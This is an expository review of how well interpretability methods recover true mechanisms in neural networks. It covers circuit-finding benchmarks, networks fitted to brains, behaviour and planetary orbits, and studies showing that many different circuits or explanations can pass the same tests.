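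Automatic circuit-finding methods either score how likely each connection in a network is to belong to the circuit or decide directly which connections to keep. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) goes through the connections one by one, replaces each one's signal with the signal from another input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these replacements at once from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the two inputs. Subnetwork Probing trains switches to turn off as much of the network as possible while preserving what it does.

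Gupta and colleagues ran these methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, but its results were too close to EAP-IG's to tell which was better. An earlier comparison on a few tasks showed little difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. It judged the methods partly against circuits that people had found by hand.

The scores in that comparison measure how well a method ranks connections, and they can overstate how well it finds the circuit. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a network has 300 connections, 15 of them in the true circuit, and a method ranks 15 false connections first, then the 15 true ones, then the other 270 false ones. Each true connection outranks 270 of the 285 false ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95. But a researcher who takes the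 top 15 connections as the circuit will get every one wrong.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, measured how much this matters. They reran the standard methods on 16 networks with known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also examined the circuits each method gives when it can keep at most as many connections as the true circuit has. Precision is the share of the chosen connections that are in the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method finds. Average precision combines the two over circuits of different sizes. The last column shows how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full network's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

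| Method | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | Average precision (mean) | Distance from network's behaviour (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| EAP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Subnetwork Probing (connections) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Subnetwork Probing (components) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

These results are far better than chance, since the median true circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of a network's connections, but they fall well short of recovering the circuit. Typically, 30 to 50 per cent of the connections a method chose were wrong, and it missed about half of the true ones. When EAP-IG was allowed a larger circuit, with a tenth of the network's connections, it found all the true ones in the median case, but about 70 per cent of the connections it chose were wrong. Tan and colleagues' own method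 learns what circuits look like from networks with known circuits, then applies this to new networks. It ranked connections about as well as the standard methods and was no better at recovering small circuits.

In the last two columns of the table, the three methods whose circuits best reproduce the network's behaviour, ACDC and the two close behind it, are also the three best at finding the true connections. Predictive accuracy is therefore informative for this kind of network, but it is not a reliable guide to which of two methods is better at finding the true connections. Subnetwork Probing on components reproduces behaviour better than EAP (0.14 against 0.17, where lower is better) but finds the true connections less well (0.35 against 0.49). Tan and colleagues explain that this can happen because part of a network can preserve the behaviour without containing the connections of the known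 circuit.

### From built networks to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network that does one thing will not give faithful results on a large language model. If so, we learn more from a method's failure on a built network than from its success. That is mostly right, but a method can also fail because of how researchers built the network. Plain EAP did poorly in the 2024 comparison, and Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in the networks, perhaps because they had trained each network until it matched its program perfectly. EAP relies on gradients, so the test may have been unfair to it. In Tan and colleagues' rerun, EAP was among the better methods at recovering small circuits.

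There is some evidence that InterpBench networks are realistic for their size. Their weights have nearly the same distribution as those of transformers that learned the same task in the ordinary way. When Gupta and colleagues used ACDC to remove parts of the networks, the effects on accuracy in ordinary transformers were also closer to those in InterpBench networks than to those in compiled ones. But these ordinary transformers were just as small and had also learned a single simple task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who built the broader benchmark *MIB*, note that tasks with known circuits stay simple because people have to design the circuits by hand.

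The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of the InterpBench networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. When they tried to add 30 new programs with the same training procedure, 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their intended programs. Such a benchmark includes only networks whose training worked, and these may be neater than average.

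Nobody has a complete, verified account of the circuits in a large trained transformer. The closest substitute is a circuit that people have worked out by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and scoring rule find different subsets of that circuit's attention heads, and that no combination finds them all. The results from the built networks would lead us to expect this, but it is weaker evidence because the circuit worked out by hand might itself be incomplete or partly wrong.

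Success on built networks also depends on there being a small, definite circuit to find, which may not be true of other networks. Built networks have one because their designers put it there and training stopped the other parts from contributing. An ordinary network, trained without that constraint, might spread a computation thinly over hundreds of parts or repeat it in several places, and then no short list of connections would be correct. A circuit-finding method would still return a list, and that list might reproduce the network's behaviour quite well.

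These benchmarks mostly test whether a method finds the right connections. Jonas and Kording had every connection in the 6502 from the start. A method that scored perfectly on InterpBench would put an interpretability researcher in the same position, with a correct list of connections for a small part of a network but still needing to work out what each component does.

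## Models fitted to brains, behaviour and planetary orbits

Neural networks can also be used to explain other systems. Researchers train a network to reproduce data from a brain, from people's choices or from moving planets, and compare its inner workings with those of the system that produced the data. The network is a hypothesis about that system, much as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were a hypothesis about a nerve fibre, though it usually has far more adjustable parameters. If a good fit usually led to the right mechanism, these comparisons should usually show that the network and the system work in the same way.

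### The mapping requirement

The philosophers of neuroscience Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, splits this requirement in two. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, or to what those parts do and how they are organised. The mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. Kaplan uses these conditions to separate models that explain from models that only describe or predict accurately.

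One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. If you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point your fingers will switch to moving in mirror image. The model describes this with one variable, φ, which is the gap between the two fingers' positions in their cycles. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement:

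rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. A small deviation from 180 degrees shrinks while the ratio is above 1/4, but once the ratio drops below 1/4, the deviation grows until the fingers are moving in mirror image. The model also correctly predicts that parallel movement becomes more erratic just before the switch. But no nerve or muscle corresponds to φ, a or b, so by the mapping requirement the model describes the switch without explaining it.

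Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, replied that some good explanations in neuroscience don't meet the requirement. One is the Gabor model of cells in the visual cortex, which describes the pattern a cell responds to as stripes that fade towards the edges. The formula for the stripes doesn't correspond to any part of the cell or its inputs, but it helps explain why the cortex uses such patterns. They are the best compromise between locating a feature precisely and measuring how fine its detail is. We can also use the formula to work out what the cortex would lose if its cells responded to other patterns, which is the kind of question Woodward wanted explanations to answer.

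Another example is normalisation, in which the combined activity of a neuron's neighbours divides its response. Circuits in several species and senses do this with different biological machinery, so an account of one circuit's machinery would miss what they have in common. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2015) also criticises Kaplan and Craver, who further claimed that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes.

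I think much of this dispute comes from people asking different questions.

The Gabor model addresses why a cell should respond to stripes, a question at the level Marr called computational. It can do that without describing how the cell's inputs produce the response. But the claim that a trained network works the way a brain does is about mechanism, so the mapping requirement seems right for it.

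### A rhythm that many circuits can produce

A model can match a system's output while its parts remain almost entirely undetermined. The neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 with a circuit that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In this circuit, three kinds of neuron fire in bursts in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm. The usual model, described in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, links them with seven inhibitory synapses, junctions through which one neuron affects another.

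Prinz and colleagues took several versions of each neuron and several strengths for each synapse, and simulated every combination, more than 20 million circuits. About 450,000 of them, or roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that met all the criteria the researchers had taken from recordings of real animals. Some of these circuits had nearly indistinguishable rhythms but very different synapses and neurons. A researcher who built one of the 450,000 would have good evidence against the 98 per cent of combinations that failed, but no reason to prefer that circuit to the rest of the 450,000.

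Stricter demands on a model's output don't narrow down its parameters much. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that all produce bursts in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the 15 adjustable parameters still varied across more than 94 per cent of the range the researchers allowed.

Real animals probably differ from one another in the same way, as Prinz and colleagues suggested, so there may be no single right answer. But each animal still has a particular set of synapse strengths, which its rhythm doesn't reveal. Interventions can reveal more. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that injecting current into an oscillating network can shift the timing of its neurons, and that experimenters can use these shifts to work out the strengths of individual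 connections.

Recording every neuron doesn't reliably reveal the connections between them either. In 2020, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete simulated networks whose connections they knew, then tried to infer those connections from the activity. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, A and C will tend to fire together, but a good method should attribute this to B and infer no direct connection from A to C. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods, with unlimited recordings from every cell, tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected.

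The errors occur when the equations used for the inference differ from those that govern the neurons. If the equations are slightly wrong, B's activity doesn't fully account for C's, and the method attributes the remainder to A. Any model of a real brain is somewhat wrong, so more data of the same kind won't fix this. Das and Fiete suggested that driving the network far from its usual state might reduce the errors. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the fruit fly's wiring diagram to help estimate how neurons causally affect one another. Its method is designed to work even when unrecorded neurons influence the ones being studied.

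### Predicting what people and monkeys see and choose

Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf, James DiCarlo and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks vision networks mainly by how well they predict recordings from monkeys' brains. Researchers show the same images to the network and the monkey. They use some of the images to fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recorded neuron's responses, then test how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to the rest. Testing on new images guards against overfitting, but the weighted sum can draw on many units, and no single unit has to correspond to anything in the brain.

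In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that such scores reveal little about mechanism. Features such as shape and texture occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture and a brain that relies on shape can both distinguish elephants from cats. The network's activity may then predict the brain's quite well, even though the two use different features. When people see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they usually call it a cat, while many standard networks classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to test models with controlled experiments of this kind, and argued that existing networks accounted for almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

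The journal published many replies alongside the article. DiCarlo and colleagues answered that the field needs models that can take any image as input, and a common way to evaluate them. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of particular networks doesn't count against the approach. Both replies reasonably defend neural networks as a tool, but neither shows that a high score on ordinary photographs identifies a mechanism. Images with conflicting cues are a better test because the rival mechanisms would produce different responses to them.

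A similar argument followed the 2025 publication in *Nature* of Centaur, a model of human decisions. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained a large language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did, and it still did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story. Critics objected that it doesn't make choices as people do. For example, people can hold about seven digits in mind, but Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256. Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when given that person's real earlier choices, but others found that its behaviour diverged from people's when it had to generate a whole series of choices itself.

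### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

The mechanism behind planetary orbits is well established, so they are a cleaner test than brains. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems its R², the share of the variation in positions that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes planets stay where they are.

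Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Newton derived the ellipses from a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned a new task. They fine-tuned it, which means giving it a little further training, to report the force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's answers for the remaining points were poor.

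They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which includes neither the distance nor the other mass. As a control, they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the formula search did not cause the errors.

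The board game Othello gave a similar result. A transformer trained on sequences of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to report the position of the pieces, it often reported a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. It had originally been trained only to predict moves, and a rough representation of the board is often enough for that. The original training still helped the transformer learn to report which colour had more pieces. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training.

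Fine-tuning changes a network, so a poor result may only show that the extra training damaged it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and repeated the orbit experiment. They left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. The stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, and the network's encoding of speed and distance deteriorated during fine-tuning. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the original network had already carried out part of the force calculation.

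This is a serious objection to Vafa and colleagues' method, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The probe's average error was 24.5 per cent, much larger than the network's errors on orbits. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe contained 1/r², but also an unexplained term that depended on distance and mass. And, as with any probe, the network may not use the information that the probe decodes.

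### Kepler's method or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found out more about how such a network might predict orbits without Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started training with an unrelated random code for each bin. Liu and colleagues found that the network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and had learned this only roughly. They instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the training inputs so that the networks would learn to handle errors in their own predictions. Then they varied how many earlier positions a network could use.

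Two positions are enough for someone who knows the force. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles its sun at distance 1 and speed 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), one step earlier it was at (0.9801, −0.1987). Without the last term, the formula puts it next at (1.0199, 0.1987), on a straight line through the first two positions. Gravity gives the planet an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, so the last term moves the prediction 0.04 in that direction, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

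Someone with a hundred positions doesn't need the force at all, because they can fit an ellipse to the points and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used probes to measure how well each network encoded the force and the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

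The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. A researcher who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore have picked one that encodes Kepler's ellipses over one that encodes Newton's forces.

These results also weaken the rebuttal by Internò and colleagues. A probe can recover the force fairly well even from a network that encodes the ellipse much better, so this level of recovery is poor evidence that the network works by calculating forces. However, Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so their two-position network may encode the force without using it.

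### Models of the retina

Networks fitted to the retina are a more encouraging case. Light-sensitive cells in the retina pass signals through interneurons to ganglion cells, which send the result to the brain. Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, which builds on this kind of network, reports that its predictions of the average response are nearly as accurate as the cells' own variability allows. The network also reproduces the retina's responses to kinds of motion and pattern that were not in its training data. Most importantly, the activity of its internal units correlates with that of interneurons that researchers recorded separately and didn't use in training.

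Researchers could then study the network to form hypotheses about the retina. For example, some ganglion cells respond when a regularly flashing light skips a flash. According to *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, dissecting a network model suggested how this and other surprising responses arise from simpler computations in the retina's circuits.

The network resembled the retina before training. It had a few layers in sequence and applied the same filters at every place in the image, much as the retina repeats similar circuits across its surface. In *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes via convolutional recurrent neural networks*, Zheng, Jia and colleagues (2021) added recurrent connections, which let a network's earlier activity affect its later activity, and found them important for encoding moving scenes.

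A correlation between a unit and a cell is not enough to meet the mapping requirement, because both might respond when the same patch of the image brightens even if their connections are quite different. A researcher who compares one cell with many units will also find some matches by chance, so they need to compare the best match with the best one from an untrained network.

### A fly's visual system, neuron by neuron

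*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that meets the mapping requirement almost literally. Each of its 45,669 units corresponds to a neuron in the fruit fly's visual system, and its 1.5 million connections follow the connectome, a wiring diagram made with electron microscopes. The paper contrasts this with networks of mammalian vision, in which layers correspond only coarsely to whole brain regions.

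The connectome gives the number of synapses between neurons, but not how strong a synapse is or how quickly a neuron responds. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left their model with 734 unknown parameters. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million. They set these parameters by training the model to detect motion in video, and used no recordings of neural activity.

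They trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's neurons respond more strongly to brightening and others to dimming. The median prediction across versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference researchers had established, and the version that was best at detecting motion was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells that feed into them are not. The models made some mistakes. For example, those that did best at detecting motion wrongly predicted that Tm4 cells become more active when a light comes on.

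Lappalainen and colleagues then tested which constraints mattered by removing some of them:

| What the researchers gave the model | Preference for brightening or dimming | Sensitivity to direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, and training on motion | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, with random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor |
| Training, and which neurons connect and whether they excite or inhibit, but not synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate, but with the wrong preferred directions |
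| Training, and only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor |

Training a model to do the fly's task was therefore not enough to make it work like the fly, but it provided something the wiring diagram alone could not.

### What the successful models had besides a good fit

The studies that came closest to the real mechanism restricted in advance how the model could work. The fly and orbit studies differ in too many ways for us to learn much by comparing them directly, so the comparisons within each study are more informative. Liu and colleagues varied how many positions a network received as input, and Lappalainen and colleagues varied how much of the wiring they fixed. In both cases, the restriction affected which mechanism the network learned.

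Lappalainen and colleagues also investigated why restrictions help, using artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built networks with known connections, trained new networks with the same connections but unknown strengths, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 per cent did. A sparse network has fewer ways to do the task, so a new network that succeeds is more likely to do it in the same way as the original. When the researchers also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the connections were.

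Predictive accuracy was a useful guide once the wiring had ruled out most of the alternatives. Among the fly models with full wiring, those that detected motion more accurately also had more realistic sensitivity to direction (correlation 0.60). But researchers have to get such a restriction from something other than the fit. The fly model depended on painstaking microscopy, and Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions. Someone who didn't know the laws might have guessed that recent positions matter most, but would then have found that restricting the model to them made its predictions worse.

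Interpretability researchers already have the complete wiring of the network they study, but they can still follow the retina and fly studies by testing an explanation on internal activity they didn't use to build it.

Even the full wiring diagram was consistent with more than one mechanism. T4c cells in real flies respond to upward motion, but the 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c cells preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. Their average errors at detecting motion were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was less than half a per cent below that of the group with the opposite preference. In that opposite group, two of the cell types that feed into T4c, Mi4 and Mi9, also had their preferences for brightening and dimming swapped. One recording from a T4c cell can rule out the models with the wrong direction, and the remaining models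 also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

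## How many different explanations pass the same tests

The three groups of fly models detected motion almost equally well, so accuracy alone could not show which group works like a real fly. Méloux and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of values for its parameters. By analogy, a test of explanations is identifiable if only one explanation can pass it.

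### Listing every explanation of a small network

Researchers can list every possible explanation of a network with a handful of units, but not of a language model. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

One search started from circuits, meaning sets of units and connections that link the inputs to the output. The researchers ran every circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each of these as a series of logic gates such as AND and OR. A reading was valid if every unit's activations were consistent with its assigned gate.

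A single unit can have several valid readings, because someone has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a unit receives signals from two earlier units, p and q, and responds like this:

| p | q | Activation | On if above 0.2 | On if above 0.45 | On if above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

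With the lowest threshold the unit computes "p OR q", with the middle one it copies p, and with the highest it computes "p AND q". Later units rule out some combinations of choices, but the number of remaining combinations multiplies from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started from algorithms. The researchers counted 56 ways of writing XOR with AND, OR and NOT that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two of them. For each, they tried every way of assigning the algorithm's intermediate values to groups of units, and measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of each placement. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

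Together the searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs. That total exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that does nothing, and most people would call those the same explanation. But some of the disagreement is real, because the two algorithms take different steps and a unit that computes OR plays a different role from one that computes AND. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why one extra unit should be enough to dismiss an entirely different account.

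### What makes the number grow or shrink

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true number of readings is higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that keep more than 70 per cent of the network.

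By contrast, the number of explanations fell as the researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute more gates at once, from one up to four. Beyond four gates, there was no statistically significant change. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity and may rely on a smaller part of itself for each one.

These two trends lead to opposite predictions for language models, which are far larger than these networks but also use a single set of weights to do far more. We can't determine from experiments on logic gates which effect is stronger.

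Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units, and they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last layers alone. Any circuit that works in the first part of the network can be joined to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has any. However, the part they searched was about the size of the XOR networks, so this is only weak evidence about large networks.

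### Whether we need a single explanation

One pragmatic response is to accept several explanations, so long as each lets people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have long accepted both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because the two versions of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the predictions that somebody tested. If a researcher disables a circuit to stop the behaviour it produces, the behaviour may continue because another part of the model can also produce it, even if the description of the circuit was accurate. A pragmatist therefore has to say which uses an explanation is meant for, and test it on those.

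The other response is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states, with a causal reason for any part left out. That would address the gap in IIA that Gupta and colleagues dealt with when they built InterpBench. Méloux and colleagues also favour testing an explanation in several ways over optimising a single score. They don't show that either change would leave exactly one explanation, and they acknowledge that narrowing it to one may be impossible.

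### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in five real language models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word next, which it can do by finding where the five words appeared earlier and copying the word that followed.

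The researchers varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each, which gave them 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band typically shared only 39 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 37 per cent for circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore had nothing to do with frequency, and the low overlap between bands does not show that the model copies rare words and common words by different mechanisms.

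*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* then tests whether the differences between circuits affect what they do. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions achieved only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy when run alone. Adding the connections that ACDC had found for just one band raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band's prompts and 73 points on the others, so those connections were hardly specialised for that band. Across the five models, the gain on other prompts was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band's own prompts.

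Adding instead the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions worked just as well, restoring at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. The largest model therefore has two non-overlapping sets of connections that can each complete the same core.

A test of necessity would not have revealed any of this. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero, because all the circuits for a given model share some essential connections. The accuracy drop alone might suggest that each is *the* circuit for copying.

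The method can detect real differences. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, with a cue at the start of the prompt to indicate which one applied. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their connections on average, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

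A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement had similar results, with 94 to 99 per cent of the gain carrying over to other bands. ACDC keeps or discards a connection for the whole prompt, so this study would probably have missed cases where two circuits used the same connection at different places in the text.

### Circuits that disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) investigated what would happen if two competent analysts examined the same model with the same software but chose different settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to work out who received a drink. The settings included the discovery method, the way of ablating parts of the model, the score used to judge a circuit, and the wording of the prompts. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan of analysis before running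 it.

The study covered 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. A fixed rule then turned each of these circuits into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, mainly giving the circuit's size and whether it was in the early, middle or late layers. Two of these statements picked at random have a 73 per cent chance of being different. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, followed by a small one in the late layers.

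Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. If we compare only circuits with the same number of connections, and consider only which layers they are mostly in, the statements differ for 27 per cent of pairs. Random circuits of matching sizes differ for 38 per cent, so the methods do find something, but not reliably enough for an auditor. The choice of score is the most influential setting, but making everyone use the same one would reduce the original disagreement only from 73 per cent to 59.

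The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale considers the objection that they might still be versions of one mechanism, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, and rejects it because the circuits don't get the same examples right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of examples. To judge whether that is a lot, Mahale uses Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with what we would expect by chance:

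kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's circuits had 60.3 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.015, which implies that about 59.7 per cent agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit is right.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

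| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Identifying an indirect object |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven settings of the analysis |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561 |
| Connections per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 (median 200) |
| Connections shared by a pair | 37 to 79 per cent on average, depending on the model | 4 per cent (median) |

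The size of the circuits probably explains much of the disagreement. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time. Many of the ten-connection circuits qualified under a score called comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing a circuit damages the model's performance. Ten connections can be important to a model without being able to do the task alone. In the Pythia study, nearly every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of its model's accuracy, so it isn't surprising that those circuits were easier to interchange.

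The evidence about individual examples conflicts less than it seems to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits agree on 78 to 93 per cent of examples in the four larger models, far more than Mahale's 60 per cent. But its circuits were also right far more often, about 88 to 96 per cent of the time on average. If two circuits are each right 88 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79 per cent of examples. At 96 per cent accuracy, they will agree on about 92 per cent. The Pythia circuits therefore agreed about as often as we would expect by chance given their accuracy, and their kappa may well have been low too.

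A low kappa also doesn't show that two circuits work differently. Two copies of one mechanism, each missing a few different minor connections, would probably fail on different examples even though they succeed in the same way. The better evidence for a common mechanism in the Pythia models is that connections found for one kind of prompt help on the others, and that a shared core accounts for most of the circuits' performance. Running the same test on Mahale's larger circuits would show whether they also share a mechanism.

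Both studies used small models, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task, but they agree that we can't treat the circuit from a single run of a circuit-finding method as *the* circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends doing at least three runs and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. That would remove much of the variation between samples of prompts, but it wouldn't help if the analyst's choice of score biases every run in the same way.

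### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applies exhaustive search to real language models by limiting it to a few neurons at a time. The company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different neurons could also cause it.

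The experiments used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and questions that take two steps. For example, a model asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

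Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the answer rarely took all twelve. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition can also produce this result, so the result is not strong evidence of rival explanations. Suppose a model's score for "Scar" is 2.5 points higher than its score for "Simba", and each of six neurons can reduce the gap by 1.5 points. Any two of them are enough to change the answer, so there are 15 minimal subsets, many with no neuron in common, even though all six neurons do the same thing. If the gap were 8 points, all six would be needed, and there would be only one minimal subset even though the neurons worked exactly as before.

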